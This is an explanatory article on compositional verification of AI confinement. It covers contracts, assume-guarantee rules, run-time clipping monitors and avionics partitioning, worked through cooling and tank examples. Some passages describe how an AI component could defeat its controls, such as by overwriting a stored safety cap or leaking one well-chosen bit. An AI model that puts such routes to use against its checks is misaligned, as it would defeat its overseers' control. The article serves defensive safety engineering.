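# Can the confinement of an AI component to one subsystem be verified compositionally?

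## What does it mean to confine an AI component?

Confinement means placing software that nobody fully trusts inside one part of a larger system and limiting how it can affect the rest. Operating systems confine programs, and aircraft makers confine flight functions that share a computer. Engineers would like to do the same with AI models, whose behaviour they can seldom specify in full. Compositional verification means proving something about a whole system from separate proofs about its parts. Engineers who combined the two might hope to prove that a system stays safe whatever the model inside it does.

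### A model in a control loop

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes software that runs the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would change future energy use, and the program picks the one predicted to use the least energy while meeting the operators' safety constraints. It sends those actions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out. The actions change the temperature of the air around the servers, and overheating would affect the people who rely on those servers.

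Newer systems have the same structure. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude models proposed a route for the Perseverance rover on Mars as a series of waypoints. Engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before transmitting them. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports drives of 210 and 246 metres.

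A *component* is a part of a system with its own behaviour, such as the neural networks, the local controller or a single temperature sensor. Its *interface* is the declared set of inputs and outputs through which designers intend it to interact with everything else. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for verifying systems with machine-learned parts, and writes an interface as four lists: inputs from other components, outputs to other components, sensor values from the environment, and actions on the environment. Components may also be connected in ways that no interface declares, for example when two programs take turns on one processor.

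A *subsystem* is a group of components inside a boundary chosen by the engineer. In the cooling example, the boundary could enclose only the neural networks, or the whole cloud program, including the operators' constraint list. If the list is inside the boundary and everything inside is treated as untrusted, the argument for confinement can rely only on the local controller's checks.

A *trace* is a step-by-step record of one possible run of the system. For the cooling system, each step might include the sensor readings, the proposed actions and the actions that the local controller carried out. A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the term and contrasted it with *liveness*, the requirement that something good eventually happens.

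Safety properties are convenient because a finite piece of a single trace can show a violation. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. A deadline can turn a liveness requirement into a safety property. "After a red light the car eventually stops" is a liveness requirement, since a car that has kept rolling for an hour might still stop. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) uses a version in which the car must stop within three seconds, so a recording only slightly longer than that can show a violation.

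### Three senses of confinement

"Confinement" can mean several different guarantees. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), for instance, defines "agent confinement" for language-model agents as limits on what the agent can observe and what it can write. The three senses that matter most for the safety of a system around an AI component are isolation, noninterference and bounded effect.

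*Isolation* means that the component can affect the rest of the system only through its declared interface. Avionics engineers call this partitioning. Aircraft traditionally had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot or the displays, so a fault in one had few ways to spread to the others. Putting several functions on one computer saves weight, power and money, but a faulty function can then monopolise the processor or overwrite another function's memory. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) cites the loss of the Phobos I spacecraft after a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

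Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" for partitioning: a shared computer should confine faults as well as an idealised system in which every function has its own processor and all communication between functions runs over dedicated lines. Functions in such a system still send each other data, so the receiving function must detect and tolerate a source that sends bad data.

*Noninterference* asks for much more: nothing observable outside the subsystem depends on what the component does. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the definition for users of a shared machine. Take any sequence $w$ of commands that the users issue. Delete every command that came from a group $G$, and write $p_G(w)$ for what is left. Then $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ if, for every sequence $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$,

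$$\mathrm{out}(w,u) = \mathrm{out}(p_G(w),u),$$

where $\mathrm{out}(w,u)$ is what $u$ sees after the machine has run $w$. Put the AI component in the place of $G$ and everything outside its subsystem in the place of $G'$. The outside must then look exactly as it would have looked had the component done nothing at all. Checking this means comparing one run with another, so no single trace can reveal a violation, and noninterference is therefore not a safety property.

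The definition leaves engineers free to choose the observers. For example, they could require that a model in a car has no influence on the brakes but let it change the music freely. The idea is still in use. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, proved a probabilistic form of noninterference for programs that call language models. The vocabulary of the 1982 paper can mislead readers. Goguen and Meseguer use "isolation" for a group that nothing flows into or out of. Partitioning is nearer to what they call "channel control", under which two groups can affect each other only through a named set of commands.

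Under *bounded effect*, the component can influence the rest of the system, but a stated property holds whatever the component outputs. The local controller in the cooling example is meant to ensure this. The cloud program surprised the operators by using winter conditions to produce colder water than normal. They did not need to foresee that proposal, because the local constraints applied to it as they would to any other. Gamble and Gao list eight practical safeguards, including human override and automatic failover to a neutral state. They present these as good engineering and do not prove that the limits hold for every possible output.

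### One number through one wire

A toy version of the cooling system separates the three senses. Suppose the model can do exactly one thing: every five minutes it sends a number $s$, a target temperature in degrees Celsius, down a single wire to a controller. Over the next five minutes the room temperature $T$ moves halfway towards the target that the controller uses. If the controller uses $s$ as it stands, then

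$$T_{\text{next}} = \frac{T + s}{2}.$$

The room starts at 22 degrees, and the safety property is that it never gets hotter than 27.

This model is isolated, since it can affect other things only through the wire. If it keeps sending 60, the room reaches 41 degrees after five minutes and 50.5 after ten. The servers fail, along with whatever depended on them, perhaps in another country. The model still complies with its interface throughout, because it sends one number of the agreed type at each agreed time.

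Now suppose the controller replaces any target above 27 with 27. The room starts below 27, the target is never above 27, and the average of two numbers that are at most 27 is at most 27. The same argument applies at every step, so the room never exceeds 27, whatever model is connected. This is a complete proof of bounded effect. Noninterference still fails, because a model that always sends 18 produces a colder room than one that always sends 27. The proof also covers only the upper temperature limit, so a model could chill the room to 5 degrees and triple the electricity bill without violating the property.

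For noninterference, the controller would have to ignore the model's output altogether, hold the room at 22 degrees and leave the output in a log inside the model's own subsystem. That suits a trial run, but a model bought to control the cooling has to influence the controller, so it usually makes sense to require noninterference only with some chosen part of the surroundings.

The proof of bounded effect depends on isolation, even though isolation looks weak in this example. If the model runs on the controller's own computer and can write to its memory, it can change the stored cap from 27 to 100 and heat the room as before. The argument about averages assumed that the model could influence the system only through the number it sent over the wire.

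Real systems have many wires, with long chains of components behind each one. Rushby, in *Composition of Critical Properties*, notes that in most systems almost every component can indirectly affect every other. He also warns that channels the designers intended can have unintended consequences. A target of 60 degrees sent on the proper wire is a simple example.

### Lampson's confinement problem

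Computer security researchers took up the question in the early 1970s. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. Access controls can stop the service from reading or changing anything the customer has not handed over, but the service may still fail to perform as advertised or leak the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson used the term "confinement problem" only for the leak. He saw no general technical remedy for bad performance short of certifying the program, though the customer would at least have the wrong outputs as evidence.

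Lampson then listed the leaks he could think of. The service could write to a file that its owner reads later. It could encode data in the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program running at the same time could pick up a message from the changes in performance. He called this last kind of channel "covert" because nobody meant it to carry information.

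Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson judged this "total isolation" quite impractical. He proposed instead that any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined, while a trusted supervisor guards the remaining channels. This is already reasoning from parts to whole, but it works only if the supervisor blocks every channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

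Lampson's problem is closest to noninterference because he worried about secrets getting out. He set aside the harm from a program that does its job badly or maliciously, but this is often the greater worry when an AI component is in a control loop, because other components act on its outputs. His consolation for the customer then helps less, since the wrong output has already heated the room by the time anyone inspects it. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that tightly limiting how much information AI agents can pass need not limit the harm they can do, because a single well-chosen bit may be enough.

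### Why prove it piece by piece?

An engineer could in principle model the complete system, including the AI component, and check every trace, but in practice the system is too large. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider an image classifier that reads colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels. It has $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible inputs, a number with more than four million digits, and a complete model would also have to include the car and the road. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, likewise treats a single faithful model of such a system as generally intractable.

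Models also change often. Vin and colleagues point out that retraining or fine-tuning a machine-learned component can invalidate all earlier analysis of the whole system. A company that analysed its car's components separately can re-examine just the one that changed, instead of testing the whole car again.

Vin and colleagues describe a carmaker that must convince regulators that its emergency braking works, using a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence). The carmaker buys a radar and a laser sensor from other firms. The radar's maker guarantees a maximum error if the car in front has at least a certain width, and the laser's maker does so if the air is free of rain and snow. The carmaker adds a camera with a machine-learned model that has no guarantee, and the braking system uses the median of the three distance estimates. When both guarantees apply, two of the three estimates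 are close to the true distance, so the median is too, whatever the camera estimates. This bounds the learned component's effect without anyone having to inspect the model. If either condition fails, the argument no longer applies and the carmaker relies on testing instead.

A compositional proof generalises this approach. It replaces the model with a *contract*, which states what the component guarantees as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. The engineer proves that the safety property holds when the rest of the system is connected to any component that meets the contract, and checks separately that the actual model meets it. The conclusion about the whole system then holds for any other model that meets the same contract, so when a supplier ships a new version, the engineer only has to repeat the check on the model.

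The work required for that check depends on the rest of the design. In the toy cooling system with the cap, the contract only requires the model to send a number on the wire, so every model that fits the wire meets it. To guarantee the same safety property without the cap, the contract must forbid the model from ever sending a number that would push the room above 27 degrees, and someone must show that the neural network complies on every input it could receive.

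## How does assume-guarantee reasoning work, and when is it sound?

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a form of compositional verification in which each proof about one component may rest on assumptions about the others, provided that another proof shows that those assumptions hold. The simplest case has two components, $M_1$ and $M_2$. An engineer who wants the whole system to have a safety property $P$ chooses a condition $A$ on the behaviour of $M_2$ and shows two things:

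1. $M_1$ satisfies $P$ in any surroundings that satisfy $A$.
2. $M_2$ satisfies $A$.

It follows that $M_1$ and $M_2$ together satisfy $P$. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses the notation $\langle A\rangle M\langle P\rangle$ for the claim that any system which contains $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $P$. The rule then becomes

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, M_1\, \langle P\rangle \qquad \langle \mathrm{true}\rangle\, M_2\, \langle A\rangle}{\langle \mathrm{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P\rangle}$$

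where "true" means that there is no assumption, and the two upright bars mean that the components run connected to each other. The premises stand above the line and the conclusion below it.

The rule is *sound*, meaning that the conclusion is true whenever both premises are. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves this for communicating programs by contradiction. Suppose a trace of the connected system violated $P$. Since $M_2$ satisfies $A$, its part of the trace is allowed by $A$. But then $M_1$ could violate $P$ in surroundings that satisfy $A$, which contradicts the first premise.

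The rule is also *complete*, meaning that if the system satisfies $P$, some $A$ makes both premises true. $M_2$ itself can serve as $A$, but this choice saves no work. If $M_2$ is a neural network, the assumption would be a full description of the network, and the engineer would still have to analyse the whole system at once. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, noted that their more general rule was complete and called this "of no significance". A proof by parts is easier only if each component works under a simple assumption.

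### A tank and a model

Take a tank that holds 100 litres and starts with 50. In every step 5 litres leave through an outlet, and a model chooses how many litres $u$, between 0 and 10, come in through a valve. If the level is $L$ before the step, then afterwards it is

$$L_{\text{next}} = L + u - 5.$$

The safety property is that the level stays between 0 and 100.

Suppose the model's supplier guarantees only that $u$ is always between 0 and 10. A model that always sends 10 keeps this guarantee but raises the level by 5 litres per step, so the tank is full after ten steps and overflows on the eleventh. A model that always sends 0 empties the tank just as fast. A fixed cap on the model's output was enough in the toy cooling system, but here the only fixed range that keeps the tank safe forever is the single value 5, so the model could not vary its output.

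The condition on the model therefore has to mention the level. The next level is between 0 and 100 exactly when $0 \le L + u - 5 \le 100$, or

$$5 - L \;\le\; u \;\le\; 105 - L.$$

At 50 litres these limits allow every setting of the valve. At 98 litres the inflow may be at most 7, and at 2 litres it must be at least 3. Let $A$ be the condition that the inflow stays within these limits, and let $M_1$ be the tank. The first premise holds by induction, because the level starts at 50 and every step that respects the limits ends between 0 and 100. Any inflow outside the limits immediately violates the property, so no less restrictive condition is enough. $A$ is therefore the *weakest assumption*. Tools can compute weakest assumptions automatically for some systems.

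The second premise fails for the bare model, as the constant 10 shows. An engineer could try to prove that this particular model always respects the limits, which would mean analysing the network. The alternative is to put a simple run-time monitor (a mechanism that checks outputs during operation) between the model and the valve. It passes on $u$ if $u$ is within the limits, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest limit:

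$$u' = \min\bigl(\max(u,\; 5 - L),\; 105 - L\bigr).$$

Now let $M_2$ be the model together with this clipping step. The second premise holds whatever number the model sends, so by the rule the tank is safe with any model. A model that always sends 10 still fills the tank in ten steps, but the clip then lowers each 10 to 5 and the level stays at 100. If the model crashes and sends nothing, the controller can use 5, which is always within the limits. When the level is between 5 and 95 litres, the clip leaves the model's permitted choices unchanged.

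### From one proof to contracts

The basic rule suits an engineer who already has both components, but a carmaker ordering parts from several suppliers needs conditions that everyone can write down before the parts exist. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) describe contracts as a technical counterpart to the legal agreements between such companies. They argue that much of the benefit comes from forcing designers to state assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated.

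A contract is a pair $(A, G)$ of an assumption and a guarantee. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) sets out the standard theory in terms of sets. The theory starts with the set of all conceivable behaviours, which for the tank are all sequences of levels, readings and inflows, including physically impossible ones. A property is the set of behaviours that have it, and a component is the set of behaviours it permits. Connecting two components means intersecting their sets, because a behaviour can occur only if both components permit it.

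A component $E$ is a valid environment for the contract if all its behaviours are in $A$. A component $M$ satisfies the contract if, connected to any valid environment, it produces only behaviours in $G$. This amounts to

$$M \cap A \subseteq G.$$

A component has to meet its guarantee only if its assumption holds. For example, a tank's contract assumes that the inflow always respects the limits, and guarantees that the level is always between 0 and 100. If somebody exceeds the inflow limits by pumping in 60 litres and the tank overflows, the tank has not violated its contract.

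For this reason, different pairs can express the same demand. The component is already free to do anything in the behaviours outside $A$, written $\neg A$, so adding all of them to the guarantee does not change the demand. *Saturating* a contract means replacing $G$ with $G \cup \neg A$, the largest guarantee that makes the same demand. The tank's saturated guarantee is "the level is always between 0 and 100, or the inflow breaks the limits at some point". Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, used the proof assistant Coq, which checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that saturation leaves the set of satisfying components unchanged. Two saturated contracts with the same environments and the same implementations are identical, so engineers can compare contracts by comparing sets.

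One contract *refines* another if it can stand in for it everywhere. For saturated contracts, $(A, G)$ refines $(A', G')$ when

$$A' \subseteq A \quad\text{and}\quad G \subseteq G'.$$

A contract that refines another has a weaker assumption, so it accepts at least the same environments, and a stronger guarantee, so it permits no new behaviour. Suppose a water company has designed its plant around a model that guarantees an inflow between 0 and 10 whenever the air is above freezing. A supplier offers a model that guarantees an inflow between 4 and 6 in any weather. The new contract refines the old one, so the company can accept it without repeating the analysis of the plant. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) states refinement for unsaturated contracts by building saturation into the formula. There, $(A, G)$ refines $(A', G')$ when $A'$ implies $A$ and $G \cup \neg A$ implies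 $G' \cup \neg A'$.

### Composing two contracts

Composition gives the contract of a system from the contracts of its components. For saturated contracts $(A_1, G_1)$ and $(A_2, G_2)$ the result is

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg G_1 \cup \neg G_2.$$

Each component delivers its own guarantee, so the system delivers both. The system's assumption describes what the two components together need from the outside world. Requiring $A_1 \cap A_2$ would be safe but stronger than necessary, because each component may already supply some of what the other needs. The terms $\neg G_1$ and $\neg G_2$ remove this excess by also allowing behaviours in which a component breaks its own guarantee. The outside world doesn't need to prevent these behaviours, because they cannot occur if the components meet their contracts.

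In the tank example, the tank's contract assumes that the inflow stays within the limits. The clipping controller can have its own contract, which assumes that the level reading is true and guarantees that the inflow stays within the limits. When the reading is true, the composite assumption always holds. If the inflow is within the limits, both contracts' assumptions hold, and if it is not, the controller has broken its guarantee, so the behaviour is in $\neg G_2$. When the reading is false, the composite assumption holds only if the tank breaks its own guarantee, which a tank that meets its contract never does. The system as a whole therefore assumes only that the reading is true, and no longer assumes anything about the inflow.

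Incer and colleagues derive the formula from requirements that they trace to Abadi and Lamport. Two components that satisfy their contracts must together satisfy the composite contract, and each component, combined with any valid environment for the composite, must be a valid environment for the other. The formula gives the strongest contract that meets these requirements. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the formula for any finite number of components. Replacing one contract with a refinement of it also refines the composite contract, so suppliers can improve their parts independently.

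The algebra also works in reverse. Suppose the tank exists and the controller does not. The *quotient* of the system's contract $(A, G)$ by the existing part's contract $(A', G')$ is

$$\bigl(A \cap G',\; (G \cap A') \cup \neg(A \cap G')\bigr),$$

and the components that satisfy it are exactly those that complete the system correctly. Let the system's contract be "the level is always between 0 and 100", with no assumption. Substituting the tank's contract gives a specification for the missing controller: assume that the tank behaves as the tank's contract says, and guarantee that the inflow respects the limits. The formula thus gives the same condition on the inflow as rearranging the tank's inequality did.

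The sets are usually infinite, so a computer cannot list them. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that represents them by constraints on named variables and computes with those constraints. The contracts here also concern one trace at a time, so they cannot express noninterference. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) extends the theory to hyperproperties, such as noninterference.

### When two components rely on each other

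The controller's contract omitted the fact that the valve can deliver only between 0 and 10 litres. If the level were 110, the upper limit on the inflow would be $-5$ litres, which the valve cannot deliver. The controller can therefore keep the inflow within the limits only if the level is already in range. But the tank keeps the level in range only if the inflow is within the limits, so each proof relies on the other.

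Abadi and Lamport (1993) explain in *Composing Specifications* that mutual dependence is hard to avoid because a component behaves properly only if its environment does, and each component is part of the others' environments. Their "Composition Principle" lets each component's guarantee discharge the others' assumptions, but they warn that this reasoning is circular and not always valid.

Their 1995 paper uses the same two programs to show both outcomes. Two variables, $c$ and $d$, start at 0. One program keeps copying $d$ into $c$, and the other keeps copying $c$ into $d$. The first program guarantees that $c$ is always 0 if $d$ is always 0, and the second guarantees that $d$ is always 0 if $c$ is always 0. By circular reasoning, both variables stay at 0 forever, which is correct.

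Circular reasoning fails if the promises say "eventually becomes 1" instead of "is always 0". The programs still keep their promises, since a program that copies $d$ will set $c$ to 1 once $d$ has become 1. The reasoning concludes that both variables eventually become 1, but both stay at 0 because each program waits for the other to change its variable first.

The difference is that "always 0" is a safety property, so any violation happens at a particular step. Suppose one of the two "always 0" guarantees failed, and consider the first step at which a variable changed. The other variable had been 0 until then, so the program that made the change broke its guarantee while its assumption still held. Violations of "eventually 1", which Abadi and Lamport call "sins of omission", never happen at a particular step, so there is no first violation to find.

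To make the argument precise, they require a guarantee to last one step longer than the assumption it depends on. For every $n$, if the environment has satisfied the assumption through step $n$, the component must satisfy its guarantee through step $n+1$. Two such components can safely rely on each other when both guarantees are safety properties:

- At the first step, both guarantees hold without any assumption, because the environment has not yet had a chance to do anything wrong.
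- If both guarantees hold through step $n$, then both assumptions hold through step $n$, so both guarantees hold through step $n+1$.

By induction, both guarantees hold forever. Their earlier paper used the more obvious form, "the assumption implies the guarantee". Lamport later pointed out that this form allows a component to break its guarantee first, as long as the environment breaks the assumption afterwards. A real component could do this only by predicting what its environment will do, but ruling it out made the theorems simpler and stronger.

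The argument depends on the delay, and it is not enough that the promises are safety properties. Suppose each component instead copies the other within the same step, so that $c$ equals $d$ at every step. Both "always 0" promises are still true of the components, but both variables can be 1 from the start. Abadi and Plotkin (1993), in *A Logical View of Composition*, describe the circular principle as sound for safety properties only under additional hypotheses. Abadi and Lamport met a related problem when they tried to prove that two joined queues, each able to hold $N$ items, behave like one longer queue. In the style of specification they were using, the claim was false until they added the condition that two components never change their outputs in the same step.

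The tank has the right order because the level at the start of a step depends only on earlier inflows, and the controller chooses the next inflow from that level. The tank starts at 50 litres, so the controller can respect the limits in the first step. The next level is then in range, so the controller can respect them again, and so on. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) develops a general algebra for proofs like this one, in which a component's outputs meet their guarantee as long as its state is safe.

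### Where the circular rule came from

Abadi and Lamport credit Misra and Chandy with the first theorem they knew of that could handle such circles. It was published in 1981 and covered safety properties of processes that send each other messages. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) used induction on the number of messages, which serves the same purpose as counting steps.

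*Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) adds two conditions to the specification of a program that shares memory with others, where programs can overwrite each other's variables. The rely-condition describes the interference the program may assume it will face, and the guarantee-condition limits the interference it may cause. An earlier method by Susan Owicki and David Gries checked each finished program separately and then checked that the proofs did not interfere with each other. Jones objected that this final check might reveal a wrong assumption after designers had already built further work on it. With his conditions, each designer could work from the specification alone. A company that buys a model faces the same problem if it learns only during integration that its controller depends on something the supplier never promised.

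Circular promises about liveness need an extra argument to break the circle. Misra and colleagues used techniques like those for proving that a program terminates. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) recounts that Stark required the promises not to form a circle, and that McMillan later found a rule for circular ones. Adding a deadline is often simpler for engineers, and it turns the promise into a safety property. Suppose each copying program must set its variable to 1 by the third step, provided the other does so by the third step. Neither program has missed its deadline by the second step, so under the one-step-longer requirement each must act by the third step without waiting for the other. Each copying program fails this test on its own, so engineers can find the flaw before connecting the two.

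A sound circular rule may also be unable to prove some true properties. Namjoshi and Trefler, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, showed that several published rules are incomplete and presented a circular rule that is both sound and complete. Maier proved the claim in the title of *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, so Namjoshi and Trefler's rule must fall outside his definition of "compositional". An engineer who cannot find a circular proof therefore cannot conclude that the system is unsafe, because the assumptions may be too weak or the rule may be incomplete.

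### What the tank proof takes for granted

The tank is safe for any model, but only if the level reading is correct, the outflow is steady and only the clipped number controls the valve. Abadi and Lamport stress that an assumption does not constrain the environment. A designer can assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but the system cannot stop anyone from doing so. Likewise, writing "5 litres leave per step" in a contract does not ensure that 5 litres leave.

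A reading that is only one step old is enough to defeat the clip. Suppose the model always sends 10. When the tank is full, the old reading is 95, so the clip computes an upper limit of 10 and lets the model's number through. The tank overflows on the eleventh step, exactly as it would without a clip. Engineers can allow for small errors by tightening the limits. If the reading $R$ is never more than 2 litres wrong, the condition

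$$7 - R \;\le\; u \;\le\; 103 - R$$

keeps the true level between 0 and 100, and the valve can always deliver an inflow that meets it. Once the error can exceed 2.5 litres this approach breaks down, because there are readings at which the tightened limits would require less than nothing or more than the valve can supply.

The outflow matters because the clip admits water on the assumption that other water will leave. When the tank holds 100 litres, the clip admits up to 5 more, which will overflow if a customer downstream has closed a tap. An upper limit of $100 - L$ would prevent this, but the model could then never keep the tank completely full while water is leaving. No similar change to the clip would protect against a burst pipe that drains 20 litres per step, because the valve can replace only 10.

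These gaps are typical of larger systems. Benveniste and colleagues report that incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use are a recurring cause of failures between companies and their suppliers. Their examples include missing information about failure modes and interference through shared resources. A faulty sensor is a failure mode, and a valve that two programs can operate is a shared resource.

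Suppose a maintenance program adds 1 litre per step through the same valve, after the clip is applied. With a model that always sends 10, the level reaches 98 after eight steps. The clip then lowers the model's 10 to 7, the maintenance program adds its litre, and the tank overflows at 101. Engineers who know about the extra litre can subtract it from the limits, but no choice of limits will help if the model can operate the valve without going through the clip.

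## What must hold before contracts can contain a faulty component?

The maintenance program in the tank example causes a flood without breaking any contract, because no contract mentions the program. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft or engines, because many dangerous situations have come from similar unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems.

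This policy is expensive for suppliers because a company that sells the same software for five aircraft has to support five certifications. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) examines whether the company could build most of the safety argument once and then show only that the component fits each aircraft.

### Hazards that ignore the interface

His example is Concorde's tyres. In normal operation the tyres carry mechanical loads between the runway and the aircraft, and they give off heat when the undercarriage retracts after take-off. An engineer can use these interactions to derive requirements, such as how much weight the tyres must bear and how well they must shed water. None of these requirements concerns the fuel tanks in the wing, but a tyre that disintegrates can pierce them.

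A different aircraft might not have this hazard. Finding out requires examining the tyres and the aircraft together, as regulators already do when they certify a whole aircraft. Interfaces describe how components interact when everything works, but much of certification concerns what happens when something breaks. Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible.

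Limiting the idea to software does not work either, since nobody can certify control software separately from the thing it controls. He therefore narrows the question further, to two programs on one aircraft. One controls the engine, and the other controls the thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Engineers study the engine controller on the actual aircraft, with assumptions in place of the reverser's software. They then study the reverser's software on the aircraft, with assumptions in place of the engine controller. Finally, they check that each program meets the assumptions made about it in the other's analysis. This is assume-guarantee reasoning between programs, with the physical aircraft included in both analyses.

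The same limit would apply to an AI model. A supplier could not certify that a model is safe wherever it is installed, but might show that it is safe in a particular data centre, alongside any other software that meets certain assumptions.

### Guarantees for a component that has failed

Verification shows that things work correctly. According to Rushby, certification must also show that they cannot go badly wrong, even when other things are going wrong. The analysis of the thrust reverser therefore needs assumptions about how a failed engine controller behaves.

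Avionics engineers already design for this. The thrust reverser may normally use sensor data from the engine controller, but it checks that the data are intact and recent, and does something safe if they are not. Ideally, each function would stay safe with no assumptions about the others, even if they behaved as if they were malicious. The clip on the tank achieves this, since it handles any number the model sends. Often some minimal assumption remains. For example, the reverser's safety may depend on the engine never running out of control, but the engine's own certification has to establish that anyway.

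Rushby splits assumptions and guarantees into a normal set and one or more abnormal sets. After a fault, a component may fall back from its normal guarantee to a weaker one, and its neighbours may then have to fall back too. He wants to avoid a "domino effect", in which the neighbours' weaker guarantees force the first component to fall back again.

Suppose the engine controller loses a sensor and stops sending thrust readings, but keeps the engine running. Without the readings, the reverser locks its doors and stops reporting their position. If the engine controller needs those position reports to run the engine, it must then shut the engine down.

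To rule this out, Rushby numbers the guarantees. Level 0 is normal operation, and higher numbers are worse. Internal faults have severity levels on a matching scale. For each component and each level $i$, engineers must prove the following:

> If the component's internal faults are no worse than level $i$, and every component it interacts with delivers a guarantee at level $i$ or better, then the component delivers a guarantee at level $i$ or better.

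In the example, the lost sensor and the locked reverser are both at level 1, but shutting down the engine is level 2, so the engine controller fails the test and its designers have to change it. They could let it use the reverser's level-1 guarantee that the doors are locked whenever the reports stop. Once every component passes, none can end up at a worse level than the most severe internal fault in the system.

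The levels also keep the number of proofs manageable. Ten components with three levels each have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations of levels, but the scheme needs only thirty proofs, one for each component at each level. The components still rely on each other, so the reasoning is circular and needs a sound rule. Rushby suggests a rule by McMillan, and he verified its soundness with the proof assistant PVS.

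He calls this duty *controlled failure*. Engineers must prove two other things about each component, under every combination of internal and external faults that its specification allows:

- *Safe function*: the component does its own job safely. An engine controller, for instance, must control the engine safely.
- *True guarantees*: the component always delivers at least one of its normal or abnormal guarantees.

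A proof of controlled failure can also cover true guarantees, because it shows which level of guarantee the component delivers. Safe function needs a separate proof, because an engine controller could send the reverser correct data while overheating the engine.

Some design habits make these proofs much easier. Rushby advises that no component should let another control its progress. If the engine controller waits for the reverser to acknowledge a message, to be sure it arrived, and the reverser has failed, the engine controller waits forever. A cooling controller that does nothing until a slow AI model answers has the same flaw. It is safer to send messages one way and have the reader handle missing ones. In one traditional technique, the reader sets a value to zero after reading it so that it can tell next time whether a new value has arrived.

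### Enforcing the interface from outside

All these proofs assume that a failed component affects its neighbours only through the quantities mentioned in the contracts. As with the stored cap in the cooling example, handling bad data carefully does not protect the reverser if the engine controller's software can overwrite its program. Adding a contract that forbids such interference does not solve this, because a failed component cannot be relied on to satisfy it. Something outside the component has to enforce the partitioning.

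Even if engineers cannot trust a failed component to leave its neighbours' memory alone, it may still deliver an abnormal guarantee. Rushby's explanation is that a component may have several parts, of which only some have failed. When the engine controller's software crashes, a mechanical backup might take over or at least shut the engine down safely. But the parts fail independently only if partitioning also separates them from each other. In the tank example, the model and the clip together still guarantee a safe inflow after the model fails, provided the model cannot alter the clip.

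Rushby's *Modular Certification Research Activities* requires partitioning to ensure that whatever the healthy components observe is consistent with some behaviour of the faulty component at its specified interface. A faulty component can then do only the damage to the others' software that it could also have done by sending the wrong messages. If a system meets this requirement, a proof that covers every possible output of a model also covers every way the model can disturb the other programs.

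With partitioning, a faulty component can therefore still do harm in two ways, by supplying faulty data or by performing its function incorrectly. Contracts have to deal with both, and aerospace engineers have sometimes missed one of them.

Ariane 501, an Ariane 5 rocket, reused a motion-measurement system that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket's greater horizontal velocity caused an arithmetic overflow in that system. The flight control system switched to the backup unit, which had failed for the same reason. The flight control system then read diagnostic output as flight data and swung the booster nozzles to their limit, which destroyed the rocket. Rushby blames unrecorded assumptions, including the assumption that only a random hardware fault could make a unit report failure. Partitioning could not have stopped the bad data, because it arrived through a channel that the designers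 intended.

Fleming and Leveson, in *Improving Hazard Analysis and Certification of Integrated Modular Avionics*, describe a less serious case. As a Boeing 747 took off, some of the flaps on the front edges of its wings retracted for about 23 seconds, and the crew received unexpected stall warnings. Two engines had sent false signals that their thrust reversers were unlocked. The flap logic retracts these flaps when the reversers open, to protect the flaps from the redirected air. Its designers had not identified that false signals could trigger it during take-off. The crew kept the aircraft flying until the flaps extended again.

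A change can do harm even when nothing has failed. Fleming and Leveson borrow an example in which one function tells others whether the flaps are extended. Its designers could compute this from the flaps or from the position of the cockpit lever. If they switch from the flaps to the lever, the signal's format and the interface document stay the same. But after a hydraulic failure, the lever can show "extended" while the flaps have not moved. Partitioning does not protect the receiving functions from this change, and only their own designers can judge its effect. Retraining an AI model can similarly change what its output means without changing the output's type.

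### Time and space partitioning

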